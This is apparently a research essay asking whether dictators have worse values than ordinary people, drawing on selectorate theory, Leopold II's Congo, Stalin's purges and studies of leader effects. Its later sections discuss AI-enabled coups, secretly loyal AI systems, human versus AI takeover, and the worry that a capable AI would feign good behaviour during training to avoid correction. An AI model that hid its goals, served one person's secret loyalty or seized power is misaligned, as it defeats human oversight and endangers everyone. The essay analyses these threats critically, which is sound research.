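Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, describes dictators who repress one group to reassure another. When an autocracy opens its economy, party officials and officers may fear that new businesspeople and opposition leaders will displace them. If these insiders could remove the ruler, he may crack down on the opposition to show them that he is still on their side. Kaire's example is Mexico, where presidents compensated the party elite for accepting reforms by turning on an opposition they had long tolerated.

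Some patterns of torture also make more sense as a response to incentives than as a result of the ruler's personality. The political scientist James Vreeland compared 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996 and found more torture in those that allowed several parties, with an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale against 2.8 in the others. If dictators tortured people mainly for pleasure, we would expect the most closed regimes to do it most. A likely explanation is that more people test the limits where some opposition is legal, and the police punish those who go too far, while hardly anyone in the harshest states dares to oppose the regime. But the gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations, so differences between rulers could still matter a lot.

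Selectorate theory can explain why dictators behave worse than presidents even if both care equally little about the public. If the theory is right, it weakens the case that dictators have worse values than elected leaders. But it doesn't show that dictators' values are as good as the average person's, because someone who leaves a province without clean water to keep his job is at least somewhat indifferent to the people who live there.

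### The stationary bandit

Dictators' good deeds are also weaker evidence of good values than they seem, because self-interest can motivate them. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps others out can collect every year, so he does better by taking only part of the harvest and leaving people a reason to plant. He will even pay for some roads and policing, since he gets a share of whatever extra the peasants produce.

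Olson's stationary bandit builds less than his subjects would want. If he takes half of all output, a road that costs $1 million is worthwhile for him only if it raises output by more than $2 million. If he expects to lose power next year, he has little reason to build it. But a selfish ruler who feels secure could still preside over fast growth, and his subjects might mistake his investments for kindness.

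The economist James Robinson objected that some autocrats had a stake in their whole economy and ruined it anyway. He thought that growth requires secure property rights and the rule of law, which tend to threaten a dictator's hold on power. That seems right for many countries, although it doesn't explain why South Korea and Taiwan grew under autocratic rule. Either way, building roads and factories is poor evidence that a ruler cares about the people who use them.

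### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example is Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once under very different institutions. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. His ministers answered to parliament, and during his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote, though richer and better-educated men had extra votes.

From 1885 to 1908 Leopold also owned the Congo Free State, where he had no parliament to answer to. His agents earned bonuses for rubber and ivory. Soldiers took women hostage until their villages met the rubber quota, and burned villages that resisted. They also cut off hands, partly to prove to their officers that they hadn't wasted cartridges. Nobody took a reliable census, so estimates of the resulting deaths range from around a million to more than ten million. Disease and hunger probably killed more people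 than bullets did.

Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so a difference in character can't explain why he governed the Congo so much worse. There he needed the support of only a small number of officers and agents, while in Belgium he needed the cooperation of a government that voters could remove. The comparison is unusually clear evidence that institutions affect how rulers govern.

Leopold may have cared about white Belgians and not about Africans, in which case he might have treated Belgians less brutally even without a parliament. Defenders of selectorate theory can point to Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese and plundered the same country from 1965 to 1997. But Mobutu's regime, though corrupt and violent, killed far fewer people than the rubber terror. Technology, the world economy and the risk of foreign criticism had all changed by then, so we can't confidently attribute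 the difference to the two men's characters.

Leopold's conduct in Belgium is weak evidence about his values, because other people made most of the decisions there. His conduct in the Congo is much better evidence. Selectorate theory implies that a ruler with a small coalition has money left over after paying his supporters, but it doesn't determine how he spends it. Leopold spent much of it on palaces and monuments. He could have lowered the rubber quotas and still paid his agents well. When missionaries and diplomats reported the atrocities, he financed a campaign to discredit them, and before handing the colony to Belgium he had its archives burned.

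Leopold's rule of the Congo suggests extreme indifference rather than sadism. He never visited, and the suffering there seems to have been a by-product of getting rubber cheaply. We don't know how many other people would have done the same in his place, but he kept going for years after he had good reason to know what was happening, even though no rival was threatening his life or throne.

### Purges and coup-proofing

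Rulers who purge their own generals and ministers have a better excuse than Leopold, because these people really can overthrow them. Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the precautions rulers take against this. A ruler may move officers around so that none of them builds up a following, or create separate forces that can fight one another, as Hitler did with the SS and Iran's revolutionaries did with the Revolutionary Guard. He may also arrest or kill the people he suspects.

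A critic of Althaus and Baumann's essay on malevolent actors argued that coup-proofing is too common among dictators to be good evidence of unusual personalities. On this view, when Stalin had much of his high command shot in 1937 and 1938, he was doing a more extreme version of what many threatened rulers do.

The critic conceded that coup-proofing can't explain violence against people outside the elite. According to its own records, the secret police shot about 680,000 people in those two years. Most were ordinary people, such as former kulaks, petty criminals and members of ethnic minorities, who had no troops and no way of seizing power. Moscow gave regional offices quotas for how many to shoot. Some historians think Stalin feared that these people would help an invader in the coming war, so he may have considered the killings a precaution. But only someone who placed almost no value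 on strangers' lives would have hundreds of thousands of them shot to guard against so vague a danger.

The Holocaust is even harder to explain by Hitler's position as dictator. Germany's Jews couldn't have overthrown him, and his regime murdered Jews from Norway to Greece. It used trains and killed workers that Germany badly needed as it was losing the war. Hitler believed that Jews were a deadly threat, but that belief came from his ideology, not from the ordinary dangers of being a dictator.

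Another answer to the critic is that many people would refuse to kill their colleagues, even to stay in power. They could resign, flee or accept limits on their rule, and many of them would never have sought a post that might require killing. Mikhail Gorbachev held Stalin's old position as head of the party. Troops killed civilians in several Soviet cities under his rule, but he never attempted the sort of massacre that might have kept the Soviet Union together, and he left office in 1991. Killing is also only one method of coup-proofing, so shooting officers he could have retired reflects what a ruler cares about.

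Suppose 30% of people with ordinary values would order suspected plotters killed if their own survival seemed to depend on it, compared with 80% of people with seriously dark values. A dictator's position would then explain a lot of this killing, since it would lead many people with ordinary values to kill. But rulers who refuse are more likely to lose power, so this explanation also lends some support to the selection argument.

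### Disasters that need no bad aims

Some of the worst things dictators do also harm the dictators themselves. To explain this, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how a rational autocrat comes to surround himself with incompetent people. Its examples include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

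In the model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable to overthrow but can't tell when. She can choose a safe policy, which always lowers her payoff, or a risky one, which does her no harm unless she is vulnerable, in which case she is overthrown. (Egorov and Sonin use "she" for rulers.) To find out whether she is vulnerable, she appoints an adviser, who receives a signal that is correct with probability *θ*. The ruler chooses *θ*, the adviser's competence, which ranges from ½ (useless) to 1 (perfect).

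She might not choose the best adviser available, because he might prefer the opposition. If he learns that she is vulnerable, he can assure her that she is safe, let her choose the risky policy and profit from her fall. A competent adviser knows when this will work. Suppose that the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time. When an adviser with *θ* = 0.95 gets a signal of danger, the chance that she really is vulnerable is

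(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

For an adviser with *θ* = 0.6, the same calculation gives about 27%. If he betrayed the ruler, the ruler would probably survive and punish him, so he stays loyal. But he misses 40% of real dangers, while the better adviser misses 5%.

Repression makes this trade-off worse over time. If the ruler represses the opposition, she faces fewer challenges, but a future government will have more reason to execute her. Losing power then becomes more dangerous, so she cares even more about loyalty and accepts worse advice. The bad advice affects all her decisions, including those where nobody is trying to betray her.

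In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler only wants to survive and doesn't enjoy anyone's suffering, but she still ends up with repression and disastrous policies. A ruined economy or a lost war is therefore weak evidence that a dictator wanted to harm his people.

Ignorance only partly excuses dictators, though. Putin's advisers may have led him to expect a quick victory in Ukraine, but that wouldn't explain why he was willing to kill the people who would die even in a quick victory. Mao may have had little idea in 1958 that the Great Leap Forward would cause a famine. But he was partly to blame for his ignorance after he purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the campaign at a party meeting in July 1959. Mao pressed on while millions more starved.

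### What happens when a ruler dies

If a ruler's position fully determined his conduct, replacing him with someone else in the same position would change nothing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested something close to this by comparing economic growth before and after leaders died in office. Deaths from heart attacks or plane crashes come at more or less random times, so any lasting change in growth afterwards is more likely to be due to the change of leader. Other changes of leader are harder to interpret, because bad economies often cause leaders to lose power.

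Jones and Olken found 57 suitable deaths of leaders between 1945 and 2000 and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death, excluding the year of death. Growth changed more than it normally does in those countries. They estimated that a leader who was one standard deviation better raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Growth sped up after some deaths and slowed after others, and the average change was almost zero.

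The effect came from autocrats. Changes in growth around the deaths of 29 autocrats had a variance 62% higher than usual, which implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. The variance was no higher than usual around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Jones and Olken found the effect particularly clear for the nine autocrats whose countries had no political parties, and couldn't detect it where parties existed. It was also stronger where there was no legislature.

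These samples are small, and a rough test suggests that a gap this large between autocrats and democrats would occur by chance about one time in eight. But the pattern makes sense, because a country's fortunes depend more on who its ruler is when fewer people can block him. An unconstrained dictator's policies should therefore be better evidence about him than a president's policies are about the president, which critics of inferring values from deeds tend to overlook.

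However, growth can depend on a leader's competence and beliefs as much as on his values. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict, which is more relevant to cruelty, and found nothing unusual, although wars were probably too rare for them to detect an effect. They also found that a leader's time in office didn't predict how growth changed after his death. That is some evidence against what one might expect from Egorov and Sonin's model, that autocrats' economic policies generally get worse the longer they rule.

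### Monarchs who inherited different abilities

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer 2025) studies 339 European monarchs in 13 states between the 10th and 18th centuries. The sample is useful because these rulers inherited the throne rather than winning it through their personalities. They differed a lot in ability, partly because royal families had intermarried for generations without knowing how much damage it did. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

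In the early 20th century, a historian rated the monarchs' intellectual ability, but his ratings might have reflected how well their countries did. Ottinger and Voigtländer avoided this problem by using inbreeding to predict ability. They estimated that a monarch one standard deviation more able gained his state about 16% more territory and 14% more urban population. More able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. Where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch's power, his ability made almost no difference.

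This result, reached by a completely different method from Jones and Olken's, supports the view that individuals matter when nobody can stop them. It also shows why national outcomes are poor evidence about values. In an exploratory analysis in the paper, intellectual ability accounted for about three quarters of the effect of inbreeding, and traits such as emotional stability accounted for much less. A country that lost territory and people under an inbred king may have had a king who was kind but not very intelligent. An able king who conquered his neighbour's cities might count as a success in these figures whatever he did to the inhabitants.

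### Why a leader's record is so hard to read

Even if leaders affect growth, it's very hard to tell which ones do. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) estimates the contribution to growth of each national leader since 1950, using a method developed for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Of about 650 leaders with enough data, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero, and autocrats weren't overrepresented among them. Autocrats' true effects do seem to vary more than democratic leaders', but growth in autocracies is also much noisier, so each leader's effect is harder to detect.

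An analyst who judged leaders by their countries' average growth rate during their time in office would make larger errors than one who assumed that all leaders were equally good. The best estimate of a leader's contribution is about one-sixth of the gap between actual and expected growth, so a leader whose country grew three percentage points faster than expected should get credit for about half a point.

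The leader with the most significant negative effect was Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991. Foreign governments responded with sanctions that crippled the economy. Since other governments chose the sanctions, it would be a mistake to infer Cédras's aims from the economic damage. People who praise Lee Kuan Yew or Paul Kagame as benevolent because their countries grew quickly make the same sort of mistake.

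### Whether any autocrats governed for the long term

Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, a pattern economists call the autocratic gamble. One explanation is that some autocrats care a great deal about their people and others only want to loot the country. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, reasoned that if so, the caring autocrats should also stand out on things a selfish ruler has less reason to provide, such as good schools and health care for the poor.

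They built an index of "long-term benevolence" from six expert ratings. Three cover equal access to education, equal access to health care, and spending on public goods rather than on favoured groups. The other three cover whether politicians give reasons for their policies, appeal to the common good, and respect counterarguments. They then compared 291 country-decades of stable democracy with 450 of stable autocracy between 1960 and 2019.

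Millemaci and colleagues found that democracies scored higher on average, by 0.74 to 1.57 standard deviations depending on the decade, after controlling for geography, religion and similar factors. They found no sign of a group of exceptionally benevolent autocracies. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded any given score. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the top 20 countries.

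Respect for counterarguments is almost part of democracy, so an index that includes it may favour democracies by construction. Millemaci and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the ratings of health, education and public spending, and most of the results held. But the narrower index no longer helped predict public investment, and the original index's ability to do so had been one of their reasons for trusting it.

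The lower average for autocracies doesn't show that autocrats have worse values, because selectorate theory predicts it even if all leaders are equally selfish. The lack of outstanding autocracies is more informative. If many autocrats were deeply benevolent and free to do as they liked, some should have given their countries better schools and clinics than most democracies have. But benevolent autocrats may not have been free to do this, because they still had to pay their generals to stay in power.

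Millemaci and colleagues may also have missed some good autocrats, because they counted a country as a stable autocracy only if it was autocratic for a whole decade. This would exclude someone like Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited Franco's powers in 1975 and helped to bring in elections two years later, as a benevolent autocrat arguably should. The results therefore suggest that benevolent autocrats who hold on to power are rare, but they don't show that benevolent people never obtain it.

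### How much to discount

To judge what a deed reveals about a ruler's values, we need to compare how likely he would be to do it if his values were dark with how likely he would be to do it if they were ordinary. By Bayes' theorem, we should multiply the odds that his values are dark by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 20% of dictators have seriously dark values. The odds that a dictator has such values are then 1 to 4 before we know anything about their conduct. The probabilities in the first two columns below are guesses, but they show how much the discount can differ between deeds.

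| What the ruler does | Chance if his values are seriously dark | Chance if they are ordinary | Chance that they are seriously dark, given the deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays his generals and neglects the villages | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Has suspected plotters killed | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Has huge numbers of harmless people killed | 10% | 0.5% | 83% |
| Privately watches torture for pleasure | 5% | 0.1% | 93% |

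Neglecting the villages barely changes the estimate, because most people who needed the generals' support would neglect them too, but killing plotters doubles it. A long series of purges adds less than one might think, since the same fear could explain all of them. Cruelty should be discounted least as evidence of a ruler's values when it did nothing to keep him in power, because the demands of his position then can't explain it.

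It is sometimes hard to tell whether cruelty served a purpose. A gruesome public execution may deter other plotters, and a ruler may make his officers take part in a massacre so that they can't safely change sides. Cruelty that he keeps secret deters nobody, so stories like the one about Hitler rewatching the film of the hangings would, if true, be strong evidence of sadism. A fanatic may also kill harmless people because he falsely believes they are dangerous, so such killings are better evidence of bad values in a broad sense than of sadism.

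Most dictators' known misdeeds resemble the first two rows of the table more than the last two. Dictators' deeds are therefore strong evidence that a few of them had monstrous values, but only weak evidence that the typical dictator has worse values than whoever would otherwise have held his office.

Pointless cruelty can help to identify a sadist, but its absence doesn't distinguish a decent ruler from an indifferent one, since neither has a reason for it. To tell those two apart, we would have to look at what a ruler gives up for people who can neither help nor threaten him. Few dictators have left much evidence of this kind, though Leopold's refusal to accept a smaller income from the Congo is one example.

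## Whether taking power with AI would select different people

Every dictator discussed so far depended on people who could have refused. Leopold needed agents to collect the rubber, and Stalin needed policemen to make the arrests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that one person or a small group might eventually be able to seize power without such help, even in an established democracy. If AI changes what it takes to win power, it could also change what sort of person wins, and past dictators might be a poor guide to future ones.

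The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to beat top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought sees three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for their own use and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

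In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the report's three authors, explains how much a plotter now needs other people. He cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who thinks soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A small part of the army can therefore succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won, which is why plotters capture radio stations. But a new regime still needs a functioning country. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it gave way to a more democratic one. An elected leader who dismantles a democracy from within also has to give his supporters a plausible ideology or excuse, which limits how openly he can grab power, but he wouldn't need one for machines that simply followed orders.

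Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They already have authority they could stretch. A commander-in-chief has a legal claim to robot soldiers' obedience, and a chief executive can demand unrestricted access to the company's best systems.

### Why the winner might be no worse than average

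Dai doubts that people who took power with AI would have worse values than the average person. In a comment on MacAskill's post *How to make the future better*, he argues that, compared with past struggles for power, taking over with AI might require less political manoeuvring and will to dominate others, and more technical foresight and appreciation of what is at stake for the long-run future.

This is plausible but incomplete. Stalin spent years making and dropping allies, and someone whose army obeyed him automatically could skip much of that work. In Anderson's study of office workers, disagreeable people gained power by intimidating colleagues and lost about as much by being ungenerous. Neither effect would matter once machines did most of the work, because machines don't need favours and can't be frightened. A person might also end up in charge of a leading AI project largely because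 he saw early how important AI would be.

However, people with foresight and a sense of the stakes can have good or bad values. Someone who realises that the winner could control the resources of many galaxies might want to protect them for everybody or to own them. Dai's argument therefore removes one reason to expect bad values without giving much reason to expect good ones. That is enough for his conclusion, which is only that it's unclear whether the winner would be worse than average.

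### Where the old selection remains

The argument applies best to the heads of AI projects. Presidents and generals have already come through elections, party promotions or military careers, so any dark traits that helped them rise would still be present when they gained access to advanced AI. They also might not need the technical foresight that Dai expects the contest to reward, because the AI could supply it. Forethought points out that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

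The heads of AI projects reached their positions differently from dictators, mostly through business and research. The studies of ordinary careers suggest that this route favours dark traits slightly, if at all, but they looked at thousands of fairly typical workers, so their results may not apply to the handful of people who lead the most advanced projects.

Someone also has to gain control of the AI before it can replace his supporters, and this could take plenty of manoeuvring. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want to give an AI system ethical constraints, but managers win the argument by saying that these would reduce productivity. In another, a popular president replaces officials with loyal AI systems despite resignations and an outcry in the press. Building in a hidden loyalty would require someone to deceive colleagues, auditors and customers, perhaps for years. A Machiavellian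 would be well suited to this, regardless of how well he understood the technology.

The need for supporters has also kept some of the worst candidates out of power. If Beria's secret police had been machines that obeyed only him, the frightened colleagues who had him arrested would probably have failed. An automated army could be commanded even by a man nobody trusts, who usually can't organise a human one. AI might therefore make the typical winner less ruthless while giving the most sadistic contenders a better chance. Once in power, such a ruler could also replace his closest allies, so even their objections might not restrain him.

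### Who would take the opportunity

To take absolute power, a person must be willing as well as able. Forethought suggests that some leaders might only consider it if they saw a clear opportunity, and a safe, bloodless coup would tempt people who would never fight a civil war. Suppose 10% of the people who could stage an AI-enabled coup have seriously dark values. The first two rows below are guesses about how many people with and without such values would go ahead.

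| | Dangerous, bloody coup | Safe, bloodless coup |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary values who would do it | 2% | 20% |
| People with seriously dark values who would do it | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that a given person with the opportunity takes it | 3.8% | 24% |
| Usurpers who have seriously dark values | 53% | 25% |
| Chance that a given person with the opportunity becomes a usurper with seriously dark values | 2% | 6% |

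In this example Dai is partly right, because the usurpers in the safe coup are better on average. But they are still two and a half times as likely to have dark values as the group they came from. Because so many more people take the opportunity, the chance of getting a dictator with dark values triples. Making coups easier could therefore improve the average dictator while making a terrible one more likely.

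Fear could weaken the filter further. If several people could seize power and each suspects the others, a fairly decent person might act first to stop someone worse. His coup would be weaker evidence about his character than a coup by someone who faced no such threat.

### A threshold on two curves

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a human who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for itself. Davidson describes the piece as a rough research note and warns that its methods and conclusions deserve less confidence than usual.

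Davidson's first argument uses two bell curves, one for how good a randomly chosen human's values are and one for a future AI system's. He expects the AI's values to be better on average by human moral standards, but he is much less certain about them, so the AI's curve is wider. He then supposes that only a human or AI with values below some threshold would seize power. Because the AI's curve is wider, its average below the threshold can be worse than the human average below it.

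For example, suppose that human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If every human and AI system below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. AI values are better on average in this example, but they vary more, so many more of them fall far below −1.

Davidson thinks, however, that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom. Their long-term goals matter less, because total power would help with almost any goal. As he puts it, "All consequentialists want to take over!" (A consequentialist judges actions only by their results.) An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate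 evidence that they had given it bad goals.

The correction should apply to humans too, though probably less. People who disregard rules also tend to disregard others, and the general dark factor, D, includes beliefs that excuse ruthless behaviour. If usurpers average 2 standard deviations below the mean in respect for rules and consent, and that respect correlates at 0.5 with benevolence, they would be 1 standard deviation less benevolent than average. With a correlation of 0.2, the gap would be 0.4 standard deviations. Both figures assume that benevolence doesn't otherwise affect who seizes power. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who might be able to take over a country.

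### The well-meaning usurper

If Davidson is right, some usurpers would sincerely want to make the world better. Forethought invented the example of Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government project to build superintelligent AI. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon, so he makes the systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, promising a more rational form of government. He may well have prevented a war, and he shows no sign of enjoying anyone's suffering.

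There are still several reasons to worry about Reeves. One is that respect for consent protects people when a ruler is wrong about what is good for them. Reeves has already overruled an entire country because he thought he knew better. When his subjects disagree with him about how to live, he will have the same reason to overrule them again.

Overconfidence is another problem. Suppose that ten decent people have the chance to take over, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of how much good they would do as ruler. If only one takes over, it is probably the person who overestimated most, and narcissism makes such errors larger.

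Dai expects this route to power to favor people who are aware of the stakes, but that awareness could make matters worse. The more someone thinks depends on the outcome, the easier it is for them to justify lying, stealing or killing to secure it. An admirable concern for future generations can therefore make a person as willing as a fanatic to use any means.

A usurper who only wanted to prevent a disaster could give power back afterwards, as the Portuguese officers who took power in 1974 did. Those who stayed on as dictators would have ignored other people's consent twice, first by taking power and then by keeping it. So a well-meaning usurper is possible, and he would probably be much less dangerous than a sadist, but his good intentions would be a poor substitute for being willing to let others refuse.

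### Comparing human and AI takeover

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor their systems far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He also expects human takeovers to select strongly for self-obsessed people with dark traits, although he thinks a secure ruler might have less reason to mistreat people.

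Sadism and revenge are central to his argument. An AI with strange goals might waste the universe, but unlike some humans, it would have no particular reason to hurt anyone for pleasure or revenge. Suppose that 95% of human usurpers would create a fairly good world and 5% would create one full of suffering. If the second kind of world were nineteen times as bad as the first was good, the two would cancel out, and human takeover would be no better on average than takeover by an AI that left the universe empty. So the comparison depends heavily on how common sadists are among usurpers and how much weight one gives to extreme suffering.

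Davidson also thinks an AI capable of taking over would be more competent than a human ruler, who might make enormous mistakes, for example by mishandling threats from other powerful actors. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who had taken over with AI would have such advice available, though they might not listen to it. The advice might even be better than what most dictators get, because a reliably loyal AI would remove the trade-off between competence and loyalty that Egorov and Sonin describe.

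Readers disagreed about whether these arguments support Davidson's conclusion. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter thought, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation.

The main reason people gave for preferring a human is that human values are at least familiar. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things humans can recognise, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems would learn. A commenter replied that AI systems often learn different goals from the ones their trainers intended. For example, a system trained to identify tumours may learn to identify rulers in the pictures instead. An AI with an unintended goal might kill everyone as a side effect, whereas almost no competent human wants humanity to die out.

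Another commenter answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred, including AI, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first commenter thought that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, so even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower would need to keep some people alive. That makes human extinction less likely, but the survivors could still live badly, and a tyrant might come to prefer AI companions.

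Another argument for the human is that even terrible people rarely have strong preferences about distant galaxies. A dictator might make life miserable nearby and leave the rest of the universe alone. But one reply pointed out that many people have ugly views about how whole societies should live. A ruler who mainly wanted to keep his power would also have reason to seize distant resources before anyone else could use them.

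Another reply is that the human in control would probably come from a fairly favourable group if an AI company kept its systems secure, but if thieves stole them, he would be someone able and willing to rob a major company or a government. A further reply is that human and AI takeovers may be hard to tell apart, since any human who took over would observe, decide and act largely through AI. Forethought warns that if the AI behind a coup only pretended to share its leader's goals, it might later take power from him.

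### Whether AI systems are as nice as they seem

Davidson's case relies heavily on his description of the AI systems of January 2025 as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind. Several people in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that the systems merely acted that way. A sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns reward and avoids correction. Developers could not then infer its real goals from its conduct, and people choosing a dictator have much the same problem with their candidates.

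The objection is stronger for future AI than for the chatbots people were discussing. Someone asked whether there was any evidence that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would stop being nice if it believed it had taken over the world. The critic conceded that the current Claude would probably keep playing its nice character, but thought a system able to rule the world would be so different that we could infer little about it from the current Claude's behaviour.

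Davidson gave a reason his premise might not last. He expected developers to rely more on automated training, which rewards a system for finishing a task, such as writing working software, whether or not it is kind or honest in doing so. This could produce systems that care about efficiency and progress and would use the future for things of little value to humans. Companies have since made such training a much larger part of AI development, so how pleasant chatbots were in early 2025 is weak evidence about the AI agents of 2026.

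No 2026 study seems to test the premise directly by comparing how people and current AI systems behave when they believe nobody can stop them. Dai quotes a writer who still holds a version of it, that today's Claude has better starting values than the American president, Elon Musk or the general public. Dai replies that AI systems could give very different answers to different people, and wonders what answers Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's model. If the people who control an AI can shape its character, an AI that takes over might inherit some of their faults. Dai also mentions reports of sycophancy, in which AI systems flatter users and agree with their bad ideas. This counts against Davidson's view that AI systems are especially honest.

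As of 2026, there also seem to be no surveys of the likely values of the people who control AI. Researchers could ask experts to rate the heads of AI projects, as Nai and Toros did with politicians, and compare the ratings with those of executives of similar rank in other industries. The raters would know these people mainly from interviews, lawsuits and news stories, so the results would have the same weaknesses as the ratings of strongmen. Former colleagues would know more, but some would have grudges and others would own shares, which could bias their ratings.

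## Whether a ruler's values would last, and whether they would improve

Leopold, Stalin and Mao all died, and other people then decided how much of their work to keep. A ruler who took power with AI might be able to control those decisions himself, perhaps for a very long time. How much his values mattered would then depend on how long they shaped policy, and on whether they improved once he was safe and rich.

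### Regimes that outlive their rulers

A dictator's death rarely ends his regime, meaning the group in power and its rules for governing. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied the 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They report in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority) that 87% of the regimes were intact a year later and 76% after five years. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

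Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because people who stage a revolt usually want to change the regime. A ruler who dies in office has typically kept the support of those around him, who have good reason to agree quickly on a successor because they have privileges to protect. Regimes built around one man are more likely to collapse when he dies. About 22% of highly personalised dictatorships did so, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions.

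Long rule also seems to make democracy less likely afterwards. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and left office after the Cold War. A year after they left, the same regime was in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31% and a democracy in 24%. When the leader had ruled for less than 20 years, democracy followed 48% of the time.

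A regime can outlast its ruler while giving up much of what he wanted. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin's death, but his successors released about a million prisoners within months, and Khrushchev denounced him three years later. Mao's party still rules China, but within a few years of his death Deng Xiaoping was letting peasants farm for profit. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, his prime minister took over smoothly, then freed some political prisoners and largely ended forced labour in the cotton harvest, while keeping power in his own hands.

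These cases fit a broader pattern. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he had ruled alone for decades. They suggest this may be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of such a reign.

The 87% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a dictator's values survive him. A successor's policies are also an imperfect guide to his values, because he might share Stalin's aims but think terror is wasteful. Successors don't always soften a dictator's policies, either. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got a pragmatist like Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung's son and grandson both kept his prison camps and the cult of the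 family.

Even so, dictators' influence has tended to weaken over time. A regime with an 87% chance of surviving each ruler's death would have only about a 25% chance of surviving ten in a row, and any of the ten successors could change course without the regime falling.

### What would make values last

Caplan treats succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. In extracts from his chapter on the subject, published on Econlib (2005), he writes that a totalitarian state needs new leaders who believe as firmly as the old ones did. But as long as freer countries exist, he argues, the state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn weakens their belief. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan sees news of better conditions abroad as a cause of the softening of past regimes, including Khrushchev's.

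So Caplan fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, such as a drug that stops ageing. He also fears movement towards a world government, because its leaders would have no freer country to compare themselves with. On Econlib (2008) he gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he admitted that this involves a lot of guesswork.

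AI might solve the succession problem even if the ruler dies. MacAskill explains how in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* defines global value lock-in as happening when many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors before some moment, but far fewer might afterwards. Values could still change within that smaller set, and a ruler could even lock in a rule for how they may change.

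Suppose a ruler with no foreign rivals wants his constitution to last. He trains an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. He then gives the AGI control of the army and police, which stop anyone from building AI systems with other loyalties. The AI systems that do the daily work will learn and change over the years, so the regime periodically reloads the original AGI and has it check whether their goals still match its own. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

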